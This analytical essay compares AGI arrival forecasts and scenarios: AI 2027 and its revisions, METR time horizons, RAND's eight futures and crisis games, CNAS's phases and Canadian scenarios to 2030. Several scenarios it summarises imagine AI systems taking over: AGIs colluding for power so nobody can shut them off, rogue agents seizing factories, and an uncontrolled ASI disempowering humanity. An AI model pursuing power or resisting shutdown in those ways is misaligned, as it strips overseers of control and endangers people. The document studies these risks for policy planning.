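Few readers take the year in a title to be a forecast's mode rather than its median. The readers of *AI 2027* included Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). An official who thought the title meant even odds of AGI by 2027 would have been planning for it a year before Kokotajlo's median and four years before Lifland's, which was 2031. The AI Futures Project added a note to the foreword on November 22, 2025, seven months after publication. The note clearly explains the difference between the mode and the median, but it would have been more useful at publication.

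### Objections to the model

In mid-2025 a computational physicist worked through AI 2027's code and published a long critique, mainly of the superexponential curve. If the horizon first doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time, then infinitely many doublings take 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, wherever the trend starts and whatever horizon a superhuman coder requires. When another reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival date was still 2035.

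Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lower the chance of superexponential growth, because the arguments for faster doublings are stronger for long tasks than for short ones. He had already changed the simulation in May 2025 to make superexponential growth more likely as horizons lengthen. This addresses the objection about nanosecond starting horizons, but not the shortage of data. METR's trend then consisted of 11 models, and the physicist drew two curves that fit them about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached infinity and the other reached a horizon of a few months. METR itself had fitted nothing more complicated than an exponential.

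The physicist also found that the simulation did not use the S-shaped curve for RE-Bench. Each forecaster had entered a range of dates for when AI would master the test, and Lifland's extended to 2031. The authors replied that the curve had informed those ranges, but later agreed that it might be better to drop RE-Bench from the method. They also apologized for publicizing a graph that did not represent the model's typical results, and replaced it. In December 2025, they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

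Their corrections moved the dates later. In May 2025, Lifland better accounted for research getting harder as the easy ideas run out. With some smaller changes, this moved the median of his time-horizon model from August 2027 to February 2029, and that of his gaps model from December 2028 to March 2030. The team later found a bug in how the simulation sped up research. Halfway to a superhuman coder, AI was supposed to make progress 1.87 times as fast in a typical case, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. This error had made the median about nine months too early.

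The critique shows that the dates came mostly from judgement and that the mathematics added less than it seemed to, but not that the judgement was bad. Even after the May corrections, 2027 was the most likely year in Lifland's time-horizon model and tied with 2028 in his gaps model.

### Later, then sooner

The forecasters changed their AGI estimates much more before *AI 2027* than they have since. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2030 by the end of 2020. Lifland's was 2060 as recently as 2021. The AI Futures Project has published both histories, and the table extends them with figures from its April 2026 update.

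| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

On December 31, 2025, the project replaced both of its old methods with the AI Futures Model, which uses METR's time horizons to help estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need, then estimates when a company will have that much. It also projects progress from that point to superintelligence.

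The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". His median for AGI was now nearly four years later than the 2027 of the title, but it had moved by only about two and a half years since April 2025. Some news articles attributed Lifland's figures to Kokotajlo because the project's website displayed Lifland's figures by default.

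Three months later, both men reversed direction and shortened their timelines. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder more than a year earlier and Lifland's nearly two years earlier. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier, to about mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and about mid-2033 for Lifland.

They gave two main reasons. First, new models had kept up the fast trend in METR's data, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. At Kokotajlo's new rate, ten more doublings would take 40 months instead of 55. Second, Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed Kokotajlo so much that he made a personal judgement to lower the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, which shortens his forecast by about another six months.

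### Where METR's scale runs out

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the 50% horizon at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

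This is faster than either curve Lifland and Jurkovic drew from their central estimates. Between the releases of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, a one-hour horizon would have grown to about 6 hours on the exponential curve and 8 on the superexponential one. It actually grew to 12. The result favours short timelines, but it doesn't show whether growth is exponential or superexponential, because a steady doubling every 3.3 months would have produced the same increase.

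METR may not be able to settle it either. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks, so it gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. In June 2026, METR also said its results for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. Kokotajlo's threshold for an automated coder is a horizon of one work year, or 2,000 hours, at 80% reliability. That is about seven doublings beyond the longest horizon METR can reliably measure, and horizons are shorter at higher reliability levels.

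In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that no one knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to estimate the date and now give the most weight to "coding uplift", how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

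The forecast date depends heavily on the starting uplift. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey, and if they were right, the same calculation gives September 2027. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, and starting from 1.2 gives May 2029. Both sources are probably biased. People who build an AI product may overrate it, while METR thinks that programmers who found AI useful were less willing to join its study. Current uplift is harder to measure than current time horizon, although it is clearer what level of uplift the forecast has to reach.

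The other new method uses the revenue of the leading AI company. That revenue has so far grown about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, and the forecasters guess what revenue would correspond to an automated coder. All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo takes this as some reason for more confidence, since he chose the inputs without working out in his head what results they would give. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams. They acknowledge they may have been biased towards confirming their existing views.

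The August update made the dates slightly earlier overall. Brendan Halstead, its third author, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, which he lowered from the model's 70% and nearly 90%. The authors also made explicit that their forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A government that expects to slow AI down, or expects the companies to, should therefore use later dates. The AI Futures Project had published no newer timelines update by early October 2026.

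### Grading the story

The project also compares the pace of real events with the story's. At 75% of the story's pace, what takes twelve months in *AI 2027* takes sixteen in reality. The April 2026 update used a pace of roughly 65%, which would mean an automated coder arrives in 2028. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated 70% to 90%. Kokotajlo settled on about 75%, which would give a date of mid-2027, and calculated that 60% would give early 2028.

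The rise from 65% does not prove that events sped up, because between the two grades the authors dropped some old predictions from the comparison and changed how they scored the effect of AI on research. The result also depends on which measures they include and how they combine them, and they are grading their own predictions.

Some of the story has held up well. Its section on early 2026 has the title "Coding Automation", and coding agents did become far more useful and popular at that time. The story has Chinese companies about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and the authors now estimate a real gap of about seven months. Revenue may even be ahead of schedule. OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026, whereas Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. (Annualized revenue projects recent sales over a full year,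 so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

The failed predictions matter more for national security. In the scenario, China's leaders nationalize AI research in mid-2026 and begin to gather the country's chips at one site. The authors think they would have heard if anything like this had happened. They also doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI are as secure as OpenBrain is in the scenario, since neither company is yet secure against current AI agents. The largest error was about public attention to AI, which has not risen in the survey they chose.

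These grades also cover the easier part of the forecast. Until the end of 2026, the scenario mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From January 2027, AI research speeds itself up, and the four milestones arrive within nine months of one another. Progress at 75% of the predicted pace is good evidence that the early trends have continued, but weak evidence that this acceleration will follow.

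## How RAND and CNAS scenarios handle the arrival date

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates several times since April 2025. Over the same period, RAND and CNAS published AGI scenarios that need no such revisions because they give no arrival date. They still involve timing, however. RAND's crisis games are set only about a year ahead, and an official could tell CNAS's phases apart only by estimating how close each country is to AGI.

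RAND has deliberately avoided dates in its work on the geopolitics of AGI, which began in December 2023. Mitre and Predd explain this choice in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. They regard timelines as uncertain, but they think AGI is credible enough that the United States should prepare for it "whenever and however it arrives, if it arrives".

### RAND's eight futures

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) presents eight scenarios for how AGI could shift power among states. It defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. It sorts the scenarios by whether one actor or several lead AGI's development, and by who ends up stronger.

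| Scenario | Who leads development | Who gains | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several actors | The United States and its allies | Allies cooperate to keep chips from rivals, and defence keeps pace with attack |
| Cold War 2 | Several actors | China, which draws level with the United States | AGI is so expensive that only the largest states and companies can build it |
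| The Wild Frontier | Several actors | Companies, criminals and other nonstate actors | AGI is cheap and easy to copy |
| The Corked Bottle | Several actors | Nobody, because a treaty restricts AGI | An accident frightens governments early enough for them to act |
| The New '90s | One actor | The United States | AI favours attackers, so Washington takes direct control of it |
| Authoritarian Advantage | One actor | China | AGI suits authoritarian government better than democracy |
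| The AGI Coup | One actor | The AGIs themselves | AGIs seek power and cooperate with one another to get it |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One actor | Nobody, because China acts to stop the leader | China believes it is about to fall behind for good |

None of the eight stories gives a year for AGI's arrival. The New '90s comes closest, with foreign rivals building AGI more than a year after American companies do and taking years longer to put it to use, but it doesn't date either arrival.

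Two of the scenarios are supposed to have no arrival date because AGI development stops, but neither story shows it stopping for good. In The Corked Bottle, the United States and China sign a treaty that opens their data centres to international monitoring, but both breach it by continuing to work on AGI. The treaty slows them down, so the scenario is about AGI arriving late. Mushroom Cloud Computing explains why China might threaten Taiwan to prevent an American lead, but it ends before showing whether the threat works. Pavel and colleagues assume that controlling key points in the supply chain would be enough to hold a rival back, but concede that it might not be.

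### Assumption-based planning

The scenarios draw on assumption-based planning, a method RAND researchers set out in a 1993 manual. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on, ask which could fail, and choose signposts, which are events that would warn them of a failure. For example, a navy that plans to supply an island through one port assumes the port will stay open. An offer from a rival country's company to buy the port would be a signpost that the navy should start looking for another route.

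Pavel and colleagues apply the method to imagined worlds instead of plans. After each story, they discuss what would have to be true for it to happen. The coalition of democracies succeeds only if the United States keeps its lead in research and talent, companies earn enough from AGI to keep investing, allies stay united on chip exports, and developers can make AGI reliable. Being first must also bring a lasting advantage, which they say is unclear because a close follower might get most of the benefits. Pavel and colleagues seldom spell out the signposts, but a reader can often work them out. For instance, if Japan or South Korea dropped its controls on chip exports to China, the coalition scenario would become less plausible.

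The assumptions in one scenario often contradict those in another. In Authoritarian Advantage, AGI is loyal and truthful, so it can give a dictator the honest advice his subordinates are afraid to give. In The AGI Coup, AGIs pursue their own goals and become so essential that nobody can turn them off. An official cannot assume both about the same system and would want to know which is more likely. Pavel and colleagues give no probabilities and ask readers to judge how plausible each assumption is.

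All the scenarios assume that AGI is possible and that it will transform the world. The authors could have made the arrival date an explicit assumption too. For example, a defence ministry might assume that AGI will not arrive before 2035 and agree to reconsider if METR's time horizon passed one month. Pavel and colleagues tell policymakers to watch for improvements in AI, but they do not name a measure or a level that should cause alarm.

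They also had little need for a date because of how they chose their scenarios. They reviewed the literature, drafted a set of scenarios and interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, including some former policymakers, about the draft. They used the interviews to develop the final eight, which they selected for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling on the "tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable" and argue that even a small chance of an enormous harm can require a response.

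This is a good reason to study unlikely events, but a government deciding how large a response to make also needs to know over what period the harm might occur. A 5% chance of an AGI coup works out to about 1.7% a year over three years, but about 0.17% a year over thirty. A government facing the smaller annual risk could spend the first decade on research before building anything.

### The evidence for 2047, and an implied earlier date

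In their RAND report, Pavel and colleagues cite one forecast of when AI will reach human level, from a survey published in January 2024 of researchers with papers in leading AI journals and conferences. According to the report, these researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would automate all human tasks by 2047. The report's only other dated forecast is McKinsey's 2017 estimate that automation could affect 400 million to 800 million jobs by 2030, an outcome that does not require AGI.

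The report's opening page mentions detailed AGI scenarios by Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo, and a later passage cites Aschenbrenner on the "intelligence explosion" that could follow AGI. Aschenbrenner's date for AGI is twenty years earlier than the survey's. The report does not discuss which date is more credible, and none of its eight scenarios requires a choice between them.

The expert interviews could have provided better evidence. The questions included whether humanity is on a path to AGI or unlikely to create it in the near term, and which of the draft scenarios was most likely. The summary of the interviews covers China, international governance and job losses, among other subjects, but it doesn't include answers to the first question or how many experts thought each scenario likely.

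Even so, the scenarios suggest that AGI will arrive fairly soon. Pavel and colleagues write that they "cannot overstate" how imperative it is for policymakers to begin preparing now. The worlds they describe also look much like 2025. The United States is usually ahead and China second, private companies do most of the work, and chip exports are the main thing governments can control. These conditions could easily hold in 2028 but are much less certain for 2047. In 2003, as long before the report as 2047 is after it, Nvidia was best known for video game graphics cards.

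The date could also affect which of the eight scenarios comes about. Suppose the first AGI costs $100 billion to train. If algorithms improve at the rate Aschenbrenner assumes, half an order of magnitude a year, training an equally capable system would cost $10 billion two years later and $1 billion two years after that. The world might therefore start in The New '90s, with one country in control, and move towards The Wild Frontier within a few years as more actors could afford to build AGI. Pavel and colleagues recognize that cheaper training would help independent developers, but they present the scenarios as alternatives, not successive stages.

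The broad conclusions of the RAND and CNAS scenarios hold for almost any arrival date. The papers favour investment in American research and talent, stronger alliances and better methods for making AI safe, but give no budget or timetable.

### How a crisis game works

RAND's games require a more definite date because players have to picture themselves in a particular meeting. RAND calls them "Day After" exercises, after a format it had used to study nuclear proliferation and then, as *Strategic Information Warfare* describes, attacks on information systems. Writing for the team soon after its first report on the games came out in October 2025, Rich Girven counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about 13 or 14 players per session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.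 Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

The reports on individual scenarios share a main title. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how a session runs. Ten to sixteen people play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security advisor. Players need no preparation, which makes it easier to repeat a scenario with different groups.

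In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis. They ask questions, discuss what the government should try to achieve and recommend a course of action. In the second turn, the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the players repeat the process. At the end they look back at their first decisions, and some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis began. Notetakers record the judgements their decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the plans, or "playbooks", they thought someone should have written.

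Smith and colleagues use this format because they expect AI policy to change in response to particular crises, and they want officials to practise responding to them. They doubt that the US government will deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, because AGI's effects are so uncertain.

### Crises dated a year or so ahead

The games are set 12 to 18 months after the day they are played. Smith and colleagues say they chose this period because AI is improving so fast that they wanted to explore what a near-term crisis could look like. They do not argue that AGI or a crisis is likely by then. Players are to assume that technology and politics have changed little beyond what the scenario specifies.

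The report on the Robot Insurgency scenario is the most precise about the year. In the first turn, players hear that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, they learn that AI agents that no one controls carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems around the world and have begun to take over factories.

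Smith and colleagues place the attack in late 2025 or early 2026. They held the four sessions over two months beginning in spring 2025, so the attack was at most about a year away, sooner than their own rule of 12 to 18 months. RAND published the report on October 22, 2025, shortly before the fictional attack was due, and the period passed without any such attack. Because nobody had given the attack a probability, its absence does not count against the exercise, and nobody can grade the scenario as Kokotajlo and Lifland grade *AI 2027*.

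In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. In the scenario, US intelligence reports that China has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. RAND's summary of the results gives no calendar year. If the crisis begins 12 to 18 months after play, as the general rule implies, a group that met in mid-2025 would have faced a Chinese deadline in the second half of 2027. This is close to the dates in *AI 2027*, but it is the Chinese government's target in a fictional scenario, not RAND's estimate.

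The Viral Uplift scenario does not depend on AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports ten runs of it with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic while several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. RAND's summary again gives no year. Misuse of a capable but narrower model could cause this crisis, so even an official who expects AGI in 2050 has a reason to take part in the exercise.

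One objection to the short period is that AI capable of taking over the world's factories would not appear in a world that had otherwise barely changed. In *AI 2027*, earlier models transform software companies, alarm governments and provoke theft by foreign spies long before anyone loses control. Players who assume that nothing else has changed since last year may therefore be practising for a crisis that could not happen quite that way. But the short period lets them spend two hours on the decision itself, without first agreeing on what the world of 2028 would look like.

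The short period also affects which of the players' suggestions would be useful in time. After the Robot Insurgency, they wanted ways to shut down dangerous machines, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI. Some thought the shutdown switches would have to be physically built in. Diplomats could perhaps open a channel within a year, but robots already in use would have no switch until their owners refitted or replaced them.

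### Whether players believed the claims

Of the three published scenarios, Two Moonshots most directly tests whether players believe claims about AGI's arrival. In its second turn, a leading American AI company says its system has crossed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI, and asks the government for support. Predd and colleagues report that players had to judge whether this claim was true and whether China could reach AGI in 12 months. Players wanted the government to track advanced AI better, at home and abroad, so that it could make such judgements.

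Players in the six sessions disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive measures, which the government could carry out only by shortening its usual procedures. Those who worried more about AI as a danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Kannegieter had feared that belief in a near deadline would lead officials towards emergency measures, and some players did reason that way.

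The Robot Insurgency reveals less about belief, because the facilitator eventually tells players who attacked. In the first turn, players did not know whether the attacker was China, terrorists or a rogue AI. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. But they could not do that and also get China's help to lock down networks quickly, which they wanted if the attacker was a rogue AI. In the second turn, the facilitator confirmed that AI agents were responsible, and players moved on to discussing what the agents wanted and how to fight them.

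Officials in a real crisis might never receive that confirmation, or might not accept it. The players seem to have recognized the problem, because they wanted the government to be able to analyse AI models and trace attacks quickly. Some pointed out that the government might have to rely on AI companies, where most of the experts work. In Two Moonshots, though, an AI company makes the claim and asks for help, so it would be a poor judge of whether the claim was true.

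In Viral Uplift, Shenk and colleagues report that players disagreed about how much difference AI makes, and that their recommendations depended on whether they saw it as a "force multiplier" for biological weapons or a "game changer". A force multiplier would make existing threats worse, and a government could respond by doing more of what it already does. A game changer might give biological weapons to people who could never have made them before. Players rated better biological surveillance and early warning as their most important need, which would help in either case.

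The results depend on who played. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency sessions, and analysts from RAND and other organizations filled the other 33. One session had only one official among its twelve players. The games are better evidence about the questions a mixed group of experts would ask than about what an actual cabinet would do, and they are not evidence about when AGI will arrive.

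### CNAS's four phases

Jacob Stokes, who wrote *Superpowers and AGI* for CNAS in August 2026, replaces the calendar with a sequence. He supposes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines the choices facing Washington and Beijing in four phases:

1. Both countries are pursuing AGI.
2. One country is on the cusp of AGI.
3. One country has AGI and the other does not.
4. Both countries have AGI.

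The length of the third phase depends on the gap between the American and Chinese arrival dates. If the United States built AGI in 2029 and China in 2030, the phase would last a year, as it would if the dates were 2049 and 2050. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies are about seven months behind, so the phase would be short if that gap held. RAND's New '90s has a gap of more than a year. A forecast of the gap would therefore be more useful than a forecast of either date for deciding what to do in the third phase.

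Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concludes that the truth is a messy mixture of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the main goal of China's AI community, as it is for Silicon Valley's, and it might never be. If China concentrated on using less capable AI throughout its economy, it could reach AGI much later than the United States without having tried to get there first.

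He also expects a delay between having AGI and gaining power from it. A country would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and this might not always work. He lists five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and the political effects of the other four. These could happen at different speeds. A state might use AGI to spread propaganda within weeks but need years to build new ships or factories.

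The phases do not specify a year, but applying them still requires a judgment about timing. Calling China "on the cusp" of AGI means that it will probably have AGI soon, and somebody has to decide whether soon means three months or three years. Stokes warns that the phases could be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders cannot observe it. In that case, Washington might still be debating whether China was close to AGI after China had already built it.

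Some of his recommendations make sense only in particular phases. He wants the United States to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, which would be pointless once China had it. He also wants the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China succeeds first. Officials would need good intelligence about China's progress to know when to switch between them.

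Stokes declines to predict AGI but calls for a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to it and key performance thresholds for the most advanced systems. Aschenbrenner used inputs such as computing power to reach his date, and the AI Futures Project used METR's performance measurements. A government office that tracked both would have most of the material for its own forecast and could update it every few months, which would be more useful to officials than a single date in a report.

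The report's summary and introduction give little evidence about timing. Stokes writes that AI is progressing at a "steady pace" and cites Stanford's *AI Index* from April 2025, which was sixteen months old when the report came out. He mentions forecasts of AGI in the "near to medium term" without saying who made them or how many years that means. He also has a reason for publishing in 2026 that is unrelated to the speed of AI. In May, the American and Chinese leaders had discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

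His first recommendation, to balance near-term and long-term bets on AI, hedges against different arrival dates, but the stipulation gives no probabilities for setting that balance. CNAS also doesn't promise that AGI will arrive. Its commentary from the previous December recommended humility as a starting point because nobody knows whether AGI is possible (CNAS, 2025).

### Defence writers who do commit to a date

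Other American defence writers have been more definite. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press in February 2026, Zweibelson expects AI that exceeds human cognitive ability, scale and scope within "the next decade or less", which means by early 2036. This milestone is closer to superintelligence than to AGI as CNAS defines it, so his claim is stronger than a forecast of AGI by the same date. He says this "should" happen and gives no percentage in the abstract, but the deadline is clear enough to check. He also predicts an "immediate and total disruption" to strategic thought, whereas Stokes expects states to need time to turn AGI into power.

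The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, is definite that AGI is coming. In *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024) describe three broad trends that lead towards it. They had followed the subject since their time at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government.

RAND gives specific years when an analysis requires them. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compares AI that assists people with AI that acts autonomously, and adds up the difference in economic growth through 2045. He estimates that giving up autonomous AI would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP. The sum needs an end year, so 2045 is not a forecast of when AGI will arrive. At RAND's European arm, Negele (2025), in *Europe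 and the geopolitics of AGI*, recommends that the EU request an expert report, to be delivered within six months if possible, because AGI may be near.

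## Canada's AI security scenarios and the 2030 horizon

RAND and CNAS give no date for AGI's arrival. Cass-Beggs and da Mota set their scenarios in 2030 and vary how capable AI is by then. The scenarios range from AI that has barely improved to a superintelligence that nobody controls, so a government that prepared for all of them would be ready for very different arrival dates. But the scenarios cover those dates unevenly and have no probabilities attached.

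### The workshop and the report

The workshop took place in Ottawa on March 26, 2025, under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The organizers had sent participants a background paper describing the scenarios, so they spent the day discussing what each one would mean for security, not which scenarios to consider or when AGI would arrive. Cass-Beggs, who previously led strategic foresight at the OECD, runs the CIGI programme that co-hosted the event.

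AI Governance Tracker dates the report to February 6, 2026. The Privy Council Office co-hosted the workshop, but the report is not an official Canadian forecast. Cass-Beggs and da Mota note that it does not necessarily reflect the views of all participants or their organizations. A few days after the report, Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight unit, published four AI scenarios. Its staff had led two of the workshop's discussion groups. *Foresight on AI* (2026) offers the four scenarios as tools for questioning assumptions, "not as predictions".

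Cass-Beggs and da Mota changed the starting point between the workshop and publication but kept the 2030 horizon. In one table, they compare stalled AI with the AI of 2025, while in the scenario they compare it with the AI of 2026. They also urge governments to prepare for the possibility of AGI or ASI in "the coming five years", a period that ends in March 2030 if counted from the workshop and in February 2031 if counted from publication.

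### Five paths to 2030

The set starts from five paths that AI capabilities might follow.

| Path | AI in 2030 | Scenarios that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | Barely more capable than today | AI Stall |
| Plateau | Better than people at many tasks, but stuck on a few key abilities | None of its own |
| Fast | Much more capable, and on track to pass human level in the following years or decades | Precarious Precipice |
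| Accelerating | AGI | None |
| Exponential | ASI | Hypercompetition, Hyperpower and Rogue ASI |

In a footnote, Cass-Beggs and da Mota explain that they could have chosen 2027 or 2035 instead of 2030. The five capability levels would stay the same, and the change would only "shift the relative probability distribution" across them. For example, the invented forecaster from the first section gives AGI a 20% chance by the end of 2027 and 68% by the end of 2035. She would put most of her probability on the first three levels with a 2027 horizon and on the last two with a 2035 horizon.

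The footnote is right about the paths, but the choice of year matters more for the finished scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that people could control ASI, particularly if it arrives soon, because control research does not seem on track to be ready in time. Moving the horizon to 2035 would give researchers five more years, which could make a controllable ASI more plausible relative to a rogue one and ASI of either kind more likely.

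The footnote also refers to a probability distribution that appears nowhere in the report. The authors call a stall unlikely and say it might take a global cyber event or another catastrophe to cause one. They don't estimate the likelihood of the other four paths, and say only that people disagree about which is most likely.

### From thirty combinations to five scenarios

Cass-Beggs and da Mota combine the five paths with two other uncertainties. One is whether users can reliably make AI systems do what they intend. The other is how many developers are at the frontier: many with similar capabilities, two (such as one American and one Chinese project), or a single developer with an unassailable lead. Five paths, two levels of control and three numbers of developers make 30 combinations, from which they choose five scenarios:

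- **AI Stall.** Many companies catch up with a frontier that has stopped moving. Nobody expects AGI to be technically possible before 2050 or later, but businesses, armies and criminals are still finding new uses for the AI they have.
- **Precarious Precipice.** AI falls short of AGI, but one breakthrough could change that at any time. Countries that adopt AI slowly fall behind, and those that adopt it too quickly risk failures in critical systems and a gradual loss of human influence over decisions.
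- **Hypercompetition.** Several companies, or the American and Chinese governments, each control an ASI, and their rivalry could lead to war.
- **Hyperpower.** One company or government controls the only ASI and could use it to rule everyone else permanently.
- **Rogue ASI.** Nobody controls the ASI, which eventually destroys or disempowers humanity.

They favoured extreme futures because these are harder to handle and planners usually neglect them. They treated the "plateau" and "fast" cases as nearly interchangeable, since people living through a plateau could not be sure it would last. For AI below human level, they kept only the cases where the AI can be controlled, partly because control seems more feasible at that level.

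The result leans heavily towards ASI, which appears in six of the 30 combinations but in three of the five scenarios. For the workshop, the organizers split Hypercompetition into corporate and state versions and Hyperpower into American and Chinese ones, so five of the seven discussions were about ASI.

This choice of scenarios is reasonable for an exercise about neglected dangers. But three of the five have ASI arriving by 2030, so an official who gave all five equal weight would put a 60% chance on it. In January 2026, a month before the report came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030. Since ASI would not come before AGI, his forecast implies at most an even chance of ASI by then.

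The authors seem to expect a narrower range of outcomes than their scenarios cover. They call the stall "highly unrealistic given recent trends" and say much the same about human control of ASI, which both Hypercompetition and Hyperpower require. They included those two scenarios because some companies and policymakers are aiming for controllable ASI. Only Precarious Precipice and Rogue ASI rest on a main assumption that the authors do not call unrealistic. A reader could take this as a forecast that AI in 2030 will be either short of AGI or out of control, but the authors never say how likely each scenario is.

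Precarious Precipice may also describe conditions that arrive before 2030. Its AI agents can complete engineering and coding tasks that would take a human expert several hours or days. METR measured a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released the same month as the report. One of the scenario's main capabilities had thus begun to appear about four years early, although other parts, such as millions of humanoid robots, are more distant.

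### The missing AGI scenario

None of the five scenarios shows a world with AGI but no ASI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota leave out the accelerating path because they expect AGI to be "highly transitory and unstable". Like Aschenbrenner, they think many fast copies of one human-level system could quickly develop a better one unless governments intervene.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described a slower transition. TIME quotes him as saying in December 2024 that after AGI the world "mostly goes on in mostly the same way", with "a long continuation" before superintelligence. He may be wrong, and he has an interest in making AGI sound manageable. But the paper cites him among the company leaders who expect AGI soon, so it should have mentioned his view of what happens next.

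If he is right, the missing scenario is important. CNAS devotes a phase to one country having AGI while its rival does not, and most of RAND's eight futures concern what states do with AGI. A Canadian official would find little in the five scenarios about a year or two in which AI could replace most office workers but could not outwit a government. Precarious Precipice covers part of this by including massive job losses to "drop-in virtual workers", although Cass-Beggs and da Mota use almost the same phrase elsewhere to describe AGI.

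The omission also makes the scenarios less useful for governments planning for a range of AGI arrival dates. The scenarios prepare them for AGI that arrives in the 2030s or later, or early enough to become ASI by 2030, but not for AGI that arrives in 2029 and improves slowly.

Some of the workshop's findings do not depend on any date. The group discussing a stall concluded that the spread of existing AI would transform national security even if the technology stopped improving. Participants discussing an American ASI thought the belief that a rival had reached ASI could matter more than whether it had. They saw nuclear confrontation as the main risk, perhaps because an adversary would strike before the power gap grew too wide. On that view, a false claim of success could cause a war years before ASI was possible.

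### The evidence on timing

Cass-Beggs and da Mota do not estimate when AGI will arrive, but they cite several kinds of evidence that it could be soon.

They begin by writing that some AI companies claim to be on track for AGI "by as early as 2027". They cite three company leaders for this and warn that companies may have reasons to exaggerate. Two of the three do not support the 2027 date. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was "probably three to five years away", which meant 2028 to 2030. Altman is cited for a blog post that gave no timeline, as VentureBeat (2025) pointed out. At about the same time, he told Bloomberg that AGI would probably come during President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029.

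Of the three citations, only a television interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, could support 2027. TIME reported that he thought AI could outsmart humans by 2026. Hassabis, the most cautious of the three, has hardly changed his date since. In May 2026 he told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner, which would be by about mid-2030.

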